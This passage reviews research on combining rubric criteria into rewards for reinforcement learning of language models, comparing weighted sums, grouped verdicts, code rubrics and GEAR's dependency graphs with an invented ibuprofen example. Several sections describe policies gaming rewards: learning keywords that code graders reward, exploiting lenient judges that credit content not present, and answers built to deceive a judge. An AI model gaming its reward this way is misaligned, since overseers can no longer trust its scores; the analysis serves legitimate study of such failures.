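| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
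| One overall rating based on the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria recovered none of it, which fits the earlier argument that no choice of weights can express a dependency. Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the loss.

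However, partial credit and a single overall rating each worked as well as ProRubric's all-or-nothing verdicts. A single overall rating also beat the weighted sum in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. The ProRubric researchers acknowledge that they have not shown a hard joint requirement to be the better rule. Their results are stronger evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores than for any particular replacement.

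Putting all the criteria in one group also meant that every answer received the same reward in 63% to 66% of the sets of sampled answers, so those sets gave GRPO no training signal. Using more groups allows more distinct rewards, but it also makes it easier for a high score in one group to offset a low score in another. ProRubric's policy still wrote 9,800 characters on average, compared with 3,000 before training, and its appropriateness score remained 17 points below the untrained model's.

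Missing criteria were also part of the problem. Adding a single criterion to every checklist raised the weighted sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The criterion was that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With ProRubric, the same addition raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The new criterion tests much the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement is unsurprising, but the result supports the older explanation that rubrics leave out important faults.

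A simpler method, fine-tuning the model to imitate good answers from RubricHub without reinforcement learning, did better on medical questions. Its appropriateness score was 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. It scored lower on two multiple-choice tests: 59.5 on MedQA and 36.0 on GPQA-Diamond, against 65.1 and 43.9 for ProRubric.

The damage from adding points also depends on the subject. The researchers used four general questions about focus, relevance and caution to compare appropriateness across fields. These are the changes from the untrained model:

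| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medical checklists often reward an answer for mentioning something, while the science criteria require derivations, so naming a topic earns no points in science. The policy can still earn points there by adding correct material that nobody requested. The study does not explain why writing improved.

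All these appropriateness scores come from a model, not from clinicians. On HealthBench's test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a version of F1). Appropriateness also fell under the weighted sum when scored by a judge related to the one used in training, but only from 78.0 to 69.8, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

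### Rules written as code

A program can express conditions that neither groups nor a single gate can. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein use a language model once to translate a rubric into Python functions, which can then score any number of answers without a judge. In one example, the code can check whether a patient has a penicillin allergy, reward other antibiotics, and penalize an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning.

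The ibuprofen rules might look like this:

```python
def score(answer):
    if answer.says_combination_is_safe:      # override
        return 0
    points = 0
    if answer.warns_of_bleeding:             # prerequisite
        points += 5
        if answer.explains_why:
            points += 3
        if answer.lists_warning_signs:
            points += 2
    advice = (answer.says_ask_doctor
              or answer.says_ask_pharmacist) # alternative
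    if answer.gives_dose and not advice:     # activation
        points -= 4
    return max(points, 0) / 10
```

This invented program gives X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 0.5. It comes close to the expert's intention, but it assumes that an earlier step has determined whether the answer warns of bleeding. The generated programs in the study mostly check for such things by searching for words.

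One function written by GPT-5.5 shows how poorly this can work. It checks whether an argument has a conclusion by searching the text for markers such as "therefore" and "so". It matches these letters even inside other words, so "person" counts as a conclusion. The function then adds two points for "cogency". A policy trained on this reward could quickly learn which strings earn points. The researchers warn about such gaming but did not test the programs in training.

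The test measured how often the programs gave the better of two answers a higher score. It used two benchmarks: HelpSteer, which contains answers that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness, and ArgQuality, which contains rated arguments. Three models each wrote the code with three levels of access to text-processing tools, which gave nine versions for each benchmark.

| Method | HealthBench (255 pairs) | HelpSteer (300 pairs) | ArgQuality (94 pairs) |
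|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly, without a rubric | 64% | 79% | 90% |
| Rubric in words, with Qwen3-30B as judge | 52% | 62% | 76% |
| Code, lowest to highest of nine versions | 40–53% | 58–75% | 67–91% |

The best version of the code beat the worded rubric on all three benchmarks, but this compares the highest of nine results with a single baseline. On HealthBench, even the best version was only about one standard error above guessing. On ArgQuality, the worded rubric reached 90% when Qwen3-14B rated each criterion from 1 to 10 instead of giving a yes or no, which removed almost all of the code's advantage.

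The programs are fast. The quickest set averaged 0.009 seconds per comparison, versus 1.7 seconds for the Qwen3-30B judge. Each program is also easy to inspect and gives the same answer the same score every time.

The experiment provides little evidence about dependencies, though. It used 5 to 14 general criteria for each benchmark, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of criteria for each question. Each criterion became a separate function, which could contain conditions, but the final score added up the functions with equal weights and so included no dependencies between criteria.

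### Graphs compiled before any answer

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks that code does together. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a fixed graph then combines the judgments. A language model builds the graph from the question and the rubric without seeing any answers, so it cannot adjust the rules to favour one.

The graph has three kinds of operation:

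- **Transform** changes a judgment into another form, such as turning a score into a yes-or-no flag.
- **Reduce** combines several judgments into one, for example by averaging them.
- **Gate** caps or cancels a score when a flag is raised.

For the ibuprofen question, a transform could turn a low score on the warning into the flag "warning missing". A reduce operation would combine the scores for the explanation and the warning signs, and a gate would cancel the combined score when the flag is raised. A second reduce operation would then add the result to the points for the warning and the advice to ask a clinician. X would keep only its credit for that advice, and Y would keep its credit for the warning. This graph is not a tree, because the warning's score feeds both the transform and the final sum.

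A program checks that the graph has no loops or missing inputs and leads to a single final score. If it finds an error, the model tries again. The first graph to pass is used without any check of its meaning, so a graph that makes the warning depend on the explanation would also pass.

In the most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the judgments fixed and changed only how they were combined into a score from 1 to 5. GPT-OSS-120B judged answers from four collections, and the results are averages over six runs. Exact agreement is the percentage of answers whose final score matched the reference score. The next two columns show how many scores were within one point of the reference.

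| Collection | Exact, weighted sum | Exact, graph | Within one point, weighted sum | Within one point, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.26% | 50.05% | 77.03% | 78.75% |
| HelpSteer2 | 40.49% | 43.75% | 82.43% | 80.81% |
| BiGGen | 41.91% | 44.51% | 80.93% | 80.49% |
| SummEval Relevance | 32.96% | 33.32% | 85.74% | 86.75% |

The graphs improved exact agreement by 0.36 to 5.79 points. The smallest gain is less than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.45 to 0.84 points. SummEval Relevance concerns one quality of a summary, so it may have few dependencies to encode.

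On HelpSteer2 and BiGGen, the weighted sum produced more scores within one point of the reference than the graphs did. On HelpSteer2, it also had a slightly smaller average error and a higher rank correlation (0.446 against 0.427). On the other three collections, the graphs improved rank correlation by no more than 0.01.

Exact agreement depends partly on how the method rounds scores to whole numbers, and the experiment changed the rounding along with the combination rule. The rank correlations hardly changed, and they are closer to what GRPO training needs.

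The graphs' advantage over other grading methods also depended on the judge. On HelpSteer2, Chen and colleagues compared the graphs with a method modelled on Prometheus, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one score. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the graphs' rate of exact agreement with the reference scores was 4.78 percentage points higher. It was only 0.25 percentage points higher with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With GLM-4.7, it was 1.04 percentage points lower, although more of the graphs' scores were within one point of the reference.

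When used to choose between two answers on RubricBench, the graphs scored 83.6% with the benchmark's human-written rubrics. OpenRubric, which uses no graph, scored 83.4% in the same test. Zhang and colleagues had reported 84.7% for GPT-OSS-120B with the same rubrics and no graph, though their procedure was somewhat different. These results show no sign that the graphs helped with these choices.

Chen and colleagues did not use the graphs as rewards in training. They also did not measure which operations caused the gains, so the gains could come from gates, different ways of averaging, or the rounding.

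### One wrong mark at a gate

All these rules depend on correct judgments, and a gate increases the effect of a mistake. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained marked 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, up from 71.7% before training. At that accuracy, a group of eight answers with one gate each would still contain at least one wrong gate verdict about 34% of the time, if the mistakes are independent.

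An invented example with the ibuprofen rubric shows the effect on learning. Suppose a gate sets the reward to zero whenever the warning in c1 is missing. The policy writes four answers that all advise asking a clinician. The judge then overlooks the warning in answer A, perhaps because A says "losing more blood" instead of "bleeding".

| Answer | Reward, correct marks | Advantage | Reward after the mistake | Advantage |
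|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warning, explanation and signs | 1.0 | 1.13 | 0 | −0.95 |
| B: warning and explanation | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| C: warning only | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| D: calls the combination safe, but has explanation and signs | 0 | −1.53 | 0 | −0.95 |

The mistake removes A's 5 points for the warning, and the gate also cancels 5 points that the judge had correctly given for the explanation and the signs. A, the best answer, now has the same advantage as D, the dangerous one. Training makes A less likely and lowers D's probability less than it should. Because only A and D list warning signs, the policy also learns to leave them out.

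A weighted sum would leave A with 0.5, which is still a serious loss because c1 carries half of the points. The difference is much greater in a long rubric. With 30 criteria of equal weight, one wrong mark removes about 3% of the reward under a weighted sum, but all of it if the criterion is a gate.

Occasional random mistakes by the judge partly cancel out over many training steps, since good answers still earn more on average, but a consistent mistake changes what the policy learns. For example, if the judge always overlooks warnings that avoid the word "bleeding", the policy learns to use that word even if it doesn't make the advice clearer.

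If the judge makes the opposite mistake and wrongly finds a warning in D, the gate opens and the dangerous answer gets the full reward of 1.0, just as it would under a weighted sum. Yu and colleagues' judge gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time on answers designed to deceive it. The gate does not stop a policy that discovers such an answer from repeating it.

A gate can also remove the learning signal even when the judge makes no mistakes. If every answer in a group lacks the warning, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. But a weighted sum would reward the most detailed defence of a dangerous claim, which the gate avoids.

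Lv and colleagues lower credit according to how doubtful the prerequisite is, so the score depends less on a single yes-or-no judgment.

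## Dependency graphs that discount unsupported credit

Lv and colleagues designed GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards) to remove false credit propagation, the fault that gave answer X a reward of 0.47. The fault can affect a chain of criteria. For example, "Names the stomach as a likely site of bleeding" builds on the explanation, which builds on the warning, so a missing warning leaves both without support.

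The same problem occurs in programming. *WEAVE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, divides a task into steps that depend on one another. A later step can pass its own tests while an earlier one is unfinished, and *WEAVE* calls the resulting points "phantom credit".

### Building the graph

Qwen3-8B builds one graph per question before training starts. It sees the question and the rubric but no answers. It begins by giving each criterion a role:

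| Role | Meaning | Ibuprofen rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Core | A main requirement | Warning (c1), explanation (c2) |
| Additional | A helpful extra | Warning signs (c3) |
| Penalty | A fault that should cost points | No advice to ask a clinician (c5) |
| Applicability | A condition that makes another criterion relevant | Gives a dose (c4) |

The roles limit which links the model may consider. A core criterion can be the parent (the more basic criterion) of another core criterion, an additional criterion or a penalty. An applicability criterion can be the parent of an additional criterion or a penalty. These rules prevent an optional, additional criterion from becoming a condition for a core one, and they allow eight of the twenty possible links between the five ibuprofen criteria.

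Qwen3-8B then labels each candidate link as a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite, an activation or no dependency. On HealthBench, it rejects about half of the 21 candidate links in an average rubric. Finally, a program removes invalid links and breaks any loops, because scoring must process parent criteria before their children.

### How a doubtful parent reduces a score

Each type of link has a retention factor, the share of a criterion's score that survives when its parent is completely absent:

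| Link | Retention |
|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 |
| Activation | 0 |

Lv and colleagues treat the judge's score as the probability that an answer meets the criterion. If q is the parent's probability, the child keeps its full score with probability q and only the retained share with probability 1 − q. On average, it keeps:

q + (1 − q) × retention

GEAR multiplies the child's score by this number, once for each parent. If a parent has prerequisites of its own, q is the parent's score after their discounts, so those discounts also affect the child's score. The reward is the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

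For the ibuprofen rubric, suppose c1 is a strong prerequisite for c2 and a weak prerequisite for c3, and c4 activates c5. Neither X nor Y gives a dose, so both score 0 on c4. "Kept" is the number from the formula.

| Criterion | Weight | X: mark | X: kept | X: points | Y: mark | Y: kept | Y: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: warns of bleeding | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.50 |
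| c2: explains why | 3 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| c3: lists warning signs | 2 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| c5: fails to advise asking a clinician | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2.32 | | | 4.97 |
| Reward | | | | **0.23** | | | **0.50** |

The reward for X, the dangerous answer, falls from 0.47 to 0.23, and the reward for Y, the correct one, rises from 0.14 to 0.50. Most of Y's increase comes from the activation link, which cancels the penalty for not mentioning a clinician. X still gets half of its reward from the warning signs, because the weak link limits the discount on their credit.

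*WEAVE* uses a stricter rule that caps each step's credit at the level of its least complete prerequisite. With the same marks, X would get 0.10 and Y 0.50. A strict cap suits programming, where tests show fairly reliably whether a step works. A language model's grading of a prerequisite is less reliable, and under a cap each grading mistake takes more credit from the steps that depend on it.

GEAR's formula is an approximation, because the exact calculation would go through every combination of met and unmet criteria, and eleven criteria have 2,048 combinations. The formula treats a criterion's parents as independent, which is wrong when they share a parent of their own. On HealthBench, the approximation changed the reward by an average of only 0.004.

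### Where soft discounts help and where they fail

A soft discount matters most when the judge's verdict is uncertain. For example, an answer may have a perfect explanation and list of signs, but a warning worded so cautiously that the judge could mark it met or unmet. Hard gating, which Lv and colleagues use for comparison, keeps the same links but cancels a criterion completely if the judge marks its parent as unmet.

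| Judge's score for the warning | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A small change in the judge's confidence moves the reward by 0.60 under hard gating and by 0.16 under GEAR. But if the judge confidently overlooks the warning and scores it 0, GEAR gives this answer 0.18, the same as an answer that lacks the warning.

GRPO's normalisation can also undo the discount. Suppose the policy writes only two answers, X and a vaguer one that also calls the medicines safe and scores 0.1 on the explanation and the signs. The flat rewards are 0.47 and 0.10, and GEAR's are 0.23 and 0.07. GEAR makes the gap much smaller, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are 1 and −1 either way. Training still favours X, the better-argued version of the dangerous claim. GEAR corrects the ranking only if some answer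 in the group gives the warning.

A wrong link can also raise a bad answer's reward, because the rules allow a core criterion to be the parent of a penalty. Suppose an answer gives a dose without mentioning a clinician, and scores 0.1 on c1 to c3 and 0.9 on both c4 and c5. With the correct graph, its reward is −0.25. If the model mistakenly also made the warning a strong prerequisite of the penalty, the reward would rise to −0.02, because the missing warning would cancel most of the penalty.

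### The training experiments

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using the rubrics that come with each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 4,500 | 500 |
| WritingBench | 900 | 100 |
| PLawBench, case analysis | 200 | 50 |

The policy wrote eight answers per question, and Qwen3-8B scored the criteria. Only the rule for combining the scores differed between methods. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the final answers against the benchmarks' rubrics. The results are averages over three training runs:

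| Policy | Combination | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Flat sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard gating | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

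GEAR beat the flat sum by 5.5 to 8.4 points in all six comparisons. The standard deviations across runs were below one point, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the gains. But these deviations don't reflect variation from the choice of test questions, and PLawBench has only 50 questions. A single run with a larger policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave a similar average gain of 6.7 points.

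Hard gating did worse than the flat sum everywhere, even though it used the same graphs as GEAR. Recording the dependencies is therefore not enough, and adding strict gates on top of a small judge may make results worse.

Lv and colleagues also put GEAR into three existing training methods, replacing only the final sum in each. The methods were the explicit version of *Rubrics as Rewards*; MeRF, which describes the reward in the policy's prompt; and RuscaRL, which shows parts of the rubric to the policy during training. Average scores rose by 5.5 to 6.4 points in all six combinations of method and policy.

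Qwen models built the graphs and did both rounds of judging, so the gains might have reflected a taste that these models share. To check this, Lv and colleagues graded the trained policies again with each benchmark's own procedure. These scores are averages over both policies:

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 61.5 |
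| WritingBench | The benchmark's own trained critic | 74.4 | 72.0 | 79.8 |
| PLawBench | Gemini | 68.1 | 65.5 | 74.4 |

The gains of 5.4 to 6.3 points are at most about a point smaller than those measured with Qwen3-32B as the evaluator. In another test, non-Qwen models served as the graph builder, training judge and evaluator, and GEAR still led by 5.9 points. People also preferred its answers in a blind comparison.

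In all of these experiments, the policies were trained on HealthBench conversations with rubrics written by physicians, then tested on other HealthBench conversations. The experiments do not show whether GEAR helps with rubrics written by a model, where the graph would be built from a list of criteria that often has errors and gaps.

### What the links contribute

Any rule that shrinks some scores changes training, so the improvement might have had nothing to do with the meaning of the links. Lv and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by altering the graph:

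| Version | HealthBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No links (flat sum) | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Same number and types of links, placed at random | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| Correct links, one retention factor for all | 60.4 | 70.0 |
| Correct links, three retention factors (GEAR) | 62.9 | 72.6 |

Random links between criteria gave no benefit. Knowing which criteria depend on which produced just over half of the gain, and distinguishing the three types of link produced the rest.

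A simpler alternative is to write the conditions into the criteria and keep the flat sum. The criterion "explains why" might become "explains why, provided that the answer warns of bleeding", and a careful judge would then give X almost nothing for it. Lv and colleagues rewrote the criteria this way from the same links. These are the average scores over the three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Both |
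|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| Conditions written in, flat sum | 69.9 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Original criteria, GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 | 73.3 |

Rewriting the criteria recovered a little over half of the gain and needs no new formula. It scored almost the same on Qwen2.5-7B as the graph with a single retention factor, perhaps because a condition stated in words also fails to separate weak links from strong ones. Rewriting also makes the judge decide two things for one criterion, which breaks the rule of one requirement per criterion. A stronger judge than Qwen3-8B might handle such criteria better, and the gap to GEAR might shrink.

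Rewriting also beat hard gating by almost six points on Qwen2.5-7B, although both express roughly the same rule. This is possibly because the judge can give a conditional criterion an intermediate score, while a hard gate requires a yes-or-no decision on the parent even when the judge is unsure.

A test of the retention factors supports the same conclusion. Lv and colleagues raised the factors to a power, where an exponent of 0 removes all discounts, 1 gives ordinary GEAR and 4 makes the discounts very severe. The last column gives their measure of false credit.

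| Power | Weak retention | Strong retention | Average score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 66.4 | 0.0922 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 70.7 | 0.0158 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 72.6 | 0.0032 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 71.6 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 68.0 | 0.0005 |

Raising the retention factors to the power of 4 leaves a criterion with an absent parent almost no credit, as hard gating does. But this version still uses the judge's probability that the parent is present, and it scored 68.0, versus 64.0 for hard gating. This suggests that much of the harm from hard gating probably comes from rounding that probability to yes or no. The retention factors don't need to be exact, since powers from 0.5 to 2 all scored at least 4 points higher than the flat sum.

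### Why flat training scores lower on a flat measure

HealthBench's official score is a weighted sum of the physicians' criteria. Flat training rewards almost exactly that sum and GEAR rewards something different, yet the policy trained with GEAR scores higher. With a perfect judge and perfect training, the policy trained with the flat reward would score at least as high as the one trained with GEAR.

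The judge is the most likely reason. A small model often credits an answer for content it does not really contain, and the policy learns to write whatever earns the credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a flat reward from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. By the end of the medical training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the score kept rising when a stronger judge was used for training.

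That study did not test Qwen3-8B as a judge, but it did test the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected only 1%. With a judge this lenient, a link between two criteria can reduce the effect of a mistake on one of them. For example, the judge might see the words "platelets" and "stomach" and credit an explanation that is not there. If it correctly finds no warning, GEAR removes most of the mistaken credit.

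GEAR may also affect the order in which the policy learns. Under a flat sum, raising X's score for the warning by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the reward. Under GEAR it adds 0.076, because a higher warning score also increases the credit for the explanation and the signs. This gives the policy a stronger incentive to get the basic requirement right, and stating the risk correctly may make the details easier to get right too.

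The two explanations predict different results when the training judge, Qwen3-8B, scores both policies on the flat sum. If the flat-trained policy mainly exploits Qwen3-8B, it should beat the GEAR policy under that judge but lose under a stronger one. If the order of learning is what matters, the flat-trained policy should lose under both. The published scores come only from the final evaluators, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

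GEAR's average gain of 6 to 7 points deserves some caution because it is several times larger than the gain Yazdani and colleagues found. They also replaced the flat sum in GRPO, but with a reward based on item response theory, which uses no links between criteria. Their Qwen3.5-4B policy met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria on average than one trained on the flat sum. This makes it plausible that a better combination rule helps, though they ran each condition only once and used a much stronger judge, GPT-5.5, which leaves a policy less to exploit.

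The gain also doesn't follow the number of links:

| Benchmark | Links per rubric | Rubrics with no links | GEAR's gain, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10.9 | 8% | 6.2 |
| WritingBench | 2.9 | 21% | 5.5 |
| PLawBench | 1.9 | 29% | 6.8 |

When a rubric has no links, GEAR's reward equals the flat sum. Yet the gain is largest on PLawBench, where 29% of rubrics have no links and the rest have few. The few links in a legal rubric may affect most of its points, for example when the reasoning depends on the facts. Habits that the policy learns from linked rubrics could also improve its other answers. Comparing the gains on questions with and without links would help show whether the graph causes the improvement.

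### Checking the leakage figures

Lv and colleagues measured false credit by using the judge's scores to find links where the child scored at least 0.5 and the parent scored less. Leakage is the average share of the rubric's positive points that the child contributes in these cases. Penalties count as positive amounts. Both prerequisite links in answer X qualify. The explanation contributes 0.24 under a flat sum and 0.07 under GEAR, and the signs contribute 0.18 and 0.12, so the average leakage falls by 57%.

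The reported fall is far larger, from 0.0922 to 0.0032, or 96.5%. The formula makes this hard to achieve, because a child with one parent keeps at least 60% of its score through a weak link and at least 20% through a strong one. Even if every link were a strong prerequisite, leakage among children with a single parent could fall by at most 80%, and Lv and colleagues report that 70% of dependent criteria have only one parent.

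The results for different retention factors make it unlikely that activation links explain a larger fall, even though these links can cancel a score completely. They cancel just as much at a power of 0.5 as at 1, so any leakage that remains among children with one parent must come from prerequisites. Lowering the power from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of the score kept across a strong link from 0.20 to 0.45, a factor of 2.2, and raises the share kept across a weak link by even less. Leakage should therefore rise by at most a factor of 2.2, but the reported leakage rose by a factor of 4.9.

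Children with two strong prerequisites, both absent, would fit that factor, because they keep 0.04 of their credit at a power of 1 and 0.2 at a power of 0.5. But to leave a leakage of 0.0032, they would have to supply 87% of the original 0.0922, or about 0.08, and only 30% of dependent criteria have more than one parent of any kind.

The published numbers are therefore hard to reconcile with the published formula if they all describe the same answers. They may come from answers by different policies, which failed different criteria. GEAR does reduce false credit, because its formula can only lower a child's score, but the 96.5% figure is not a reliable measure of the reduction. On human-labelled cases, the reduction was 88%.

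### Why so little justified credit survives

A second measure looks at links where both the parent and the child score at least 0.5. Preservation is the average share of its score that the child keeps:

| Rule | Leakage | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 0.0922 | 100% |
| Hard gating | 0 | 19% |
| GEAR | 0.0032 | 27% |

When a child has one parent that scores 0.5 and has no prerequisites of its own, GEAR's formula preserves 80% of the child's credit through a weak link, 60% through a strong one and 50% through an activation, and it preserves more if the parent scores higher. In simple cases like this, GEAR therefore can't be discarding nearly three quarters of justified credit, as it would be if the credit on these links were really justified.

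The low figure can arise because the measure checks one link at a time. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric also has the criterion "names the stomach as a likely site", with the explanation as a strong prerequisite. In X, the explanation scores 0.8 and the new criterion 0.9, so the measure counts this link as satisfied. But GEAR has already cut the explanation to 0.22 because the warning is missing, so the new criterion keeps only 38% of its score. This second cut is correct because X denies any bleeding risk, but the measure counts it as a loss of justified credit.

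The same happens when a child has two parents and only one of them fails. The 19% figure for hard gating suggests that such cases are very common. A hard gate preserves the full score when every condition above a criterion holds, so around four in five of the supposedly satisfied links must lead to a criterion with another condition above it that failed. Either the answers often fail basic requirements, or the graphs contain too many conditions. On HealthBench, roughly eight of the eleven criteria in a rubric depend on another one.

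The 27% figure thus reflects both correct and excessive discounts. When people decided which dependencies were satisfied, GEAR preserved 65% and hard gating preserved 23%. Some loss may also be harmless in training, because GRPO removes any discount that affects every answer in a group equally.

### GEAR and the trees that made no difference

In *From Structure to Validity*, combining scores up a tree did slightly worse than a flat sum. That seems to contradict GEAR, but the two experiments tested different things:

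| | Tree aggregation | GEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Group criteria on related subjects | Record prerequisites and activations |
| When one criterion fails | The answer loses that criterion's points | The criteria that depend on it lose points too |
| Task | Score two existing answers | Train a policy that writes new ones |
| Measure | How often the preferred answer scores higher | Average rubric score after training |
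| Change from the flat sum | −0.6 and −1.7 points with two judges | +6.2 and +7.3 points with two policies |

The difference in links would be enough to explain the results. The tree was only another weighted sum, so its failure to help is weak evidence about whether links that withhold credit would help.

The combination rule's effect also depends on whether it is used to choose among existing answers or to train a policy. In a collection of existing answers, few may combine a good explanation with a denial of the risk, so a rule that handles them correctly changes few choices. Training makes a policy produce more of whatever the reward scores too highly. A fault that affects one answer in fifty at the start can then become common, which makes the combination rule much more important. Chen and colleagues, who compiled rubrics into graphs of small operations, allowed one criterion to cancel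 another's credit, but they also scored existing answers and found hardly any improvement in ranking.

Scoring the same 1,500 pairs with GEAR would show whether prerequisite links help choose between existing answers. Training a policy on the tree's reward would complete the comparison, and the result should be close to that of training on a flat sum with the same leaf weights.

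## Should people validate rubric graphs?

In GEAR's experiments, a small language model built the dependency graphs, and nobody corrected them before policies were trained on them. People could instead check the criteria and links before training, producing a human-validated rubric graph. Whether that is worth the extra work depends on how many links models get wrong and how much harm the wrong links do.

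### What a check would cover

A reviewer would look for six kinds of error. The table adds each error to the ibuprofen rubric, one at a time, and shows the rewards GEAR's formula would then give three answers. X calls the two medicines safe together but gets everything else right. Y only warns of bleeding. Z, a new answer, warns of bleeding, lists the signs and recommends a clinician, but doesn't explain the interaction. Z's marks are 0.9 for c1 and c3, 0.1 for c2, and 0 for c4 and c5.

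| Error | Example | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Missing criterion | The rubric has no criterion for the warning | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Missing link | The explanation does not depend on the warning | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| False link | The warning signs also depend strongly on the explanation | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Wrong direction | The warning depends strongly on the explanation | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
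| Wrong type | The dose is a weak prerequisite for the penalty in c5 instead of activating it | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Wrong strength | The explanation depends only weakly on the warning | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The missing criterion does the most damage, and adding links can't fix it because links only connect criteria already in the rubric. The reversed link also ranks the dangerous answer above both correct ones.

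The false link is harder to notice because it widens the gap between X and Y, so anyone who tested the graph on only those two answers would think the link was an improvement. The harm appears only in Z, which loses credit for a useful list. Reviewers therefore need to test a link on good answers as well as bad ones.

Two questions are enough to check most pairs of criteria for dependence. How much is the second criterion worth in an answer that fails the first, and how much is the first worth in an answer that fails the second? A criterion depends strongly on the other if it loses most of its worth when the other fails.

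### What people found in GEAR's graphs

Lv and colleagues audited 180 of the links their model had kept, 60 from each benchmark. Two annotators labelled each link independently before an adjudication step. They accepted 165 of the links (91.7%) as real dependencies, and 144 of those (87.3%) had the right type. The remaining one in five links either weren't real dependencies or had the wrong type.

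The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make two people agree on 40% of links, a kappa of 0.80 means that they agreed on 88%.

The 91.7% is an average over three very different benchmarks. The audit covered roughly one in 900 of HealthBench's approximately 54,600 links, compared with one in eight for PLawBench. The published figure is not broken down by benchmark. If all 15 invalid links came from HealthBench, only 75% of its audited links would be valid.

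The audit also started from links that the model had kept, so it could not measure how many real dependencies the model missed. An average HealthBench rubric has about 120 ordered pairs of criteria. The rules about roles excluded about 99 of these before the model considered any links, and the model kept about half of the other 21. If 5% of the omitted pairs were real dependencies, not counting reversals of existing links, the rubric would lack about five links, and its ten or so valid links would cover only two thirds of the real dependencies.

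Some of the role rules do exclude real dependencies. For example, an additional criterion can never be a parent. If the ibuprofen rubric also had the criterion "says which warning signs need emergency care", the model would probably class both it and c3 as additional. The model could then never link the two, even though the new criterion makes little sense without the list.

In a second test, people labelled 300 dependency cases before seeing how any method had scored them. GEAR reduced the average false credit from 0.082 to 0.010 in cases where they judged that a condition had failed. It also removed about a third of the credit in cases where they judged that the condition held, and the figures don't show how much of that loss comes from wrong links.

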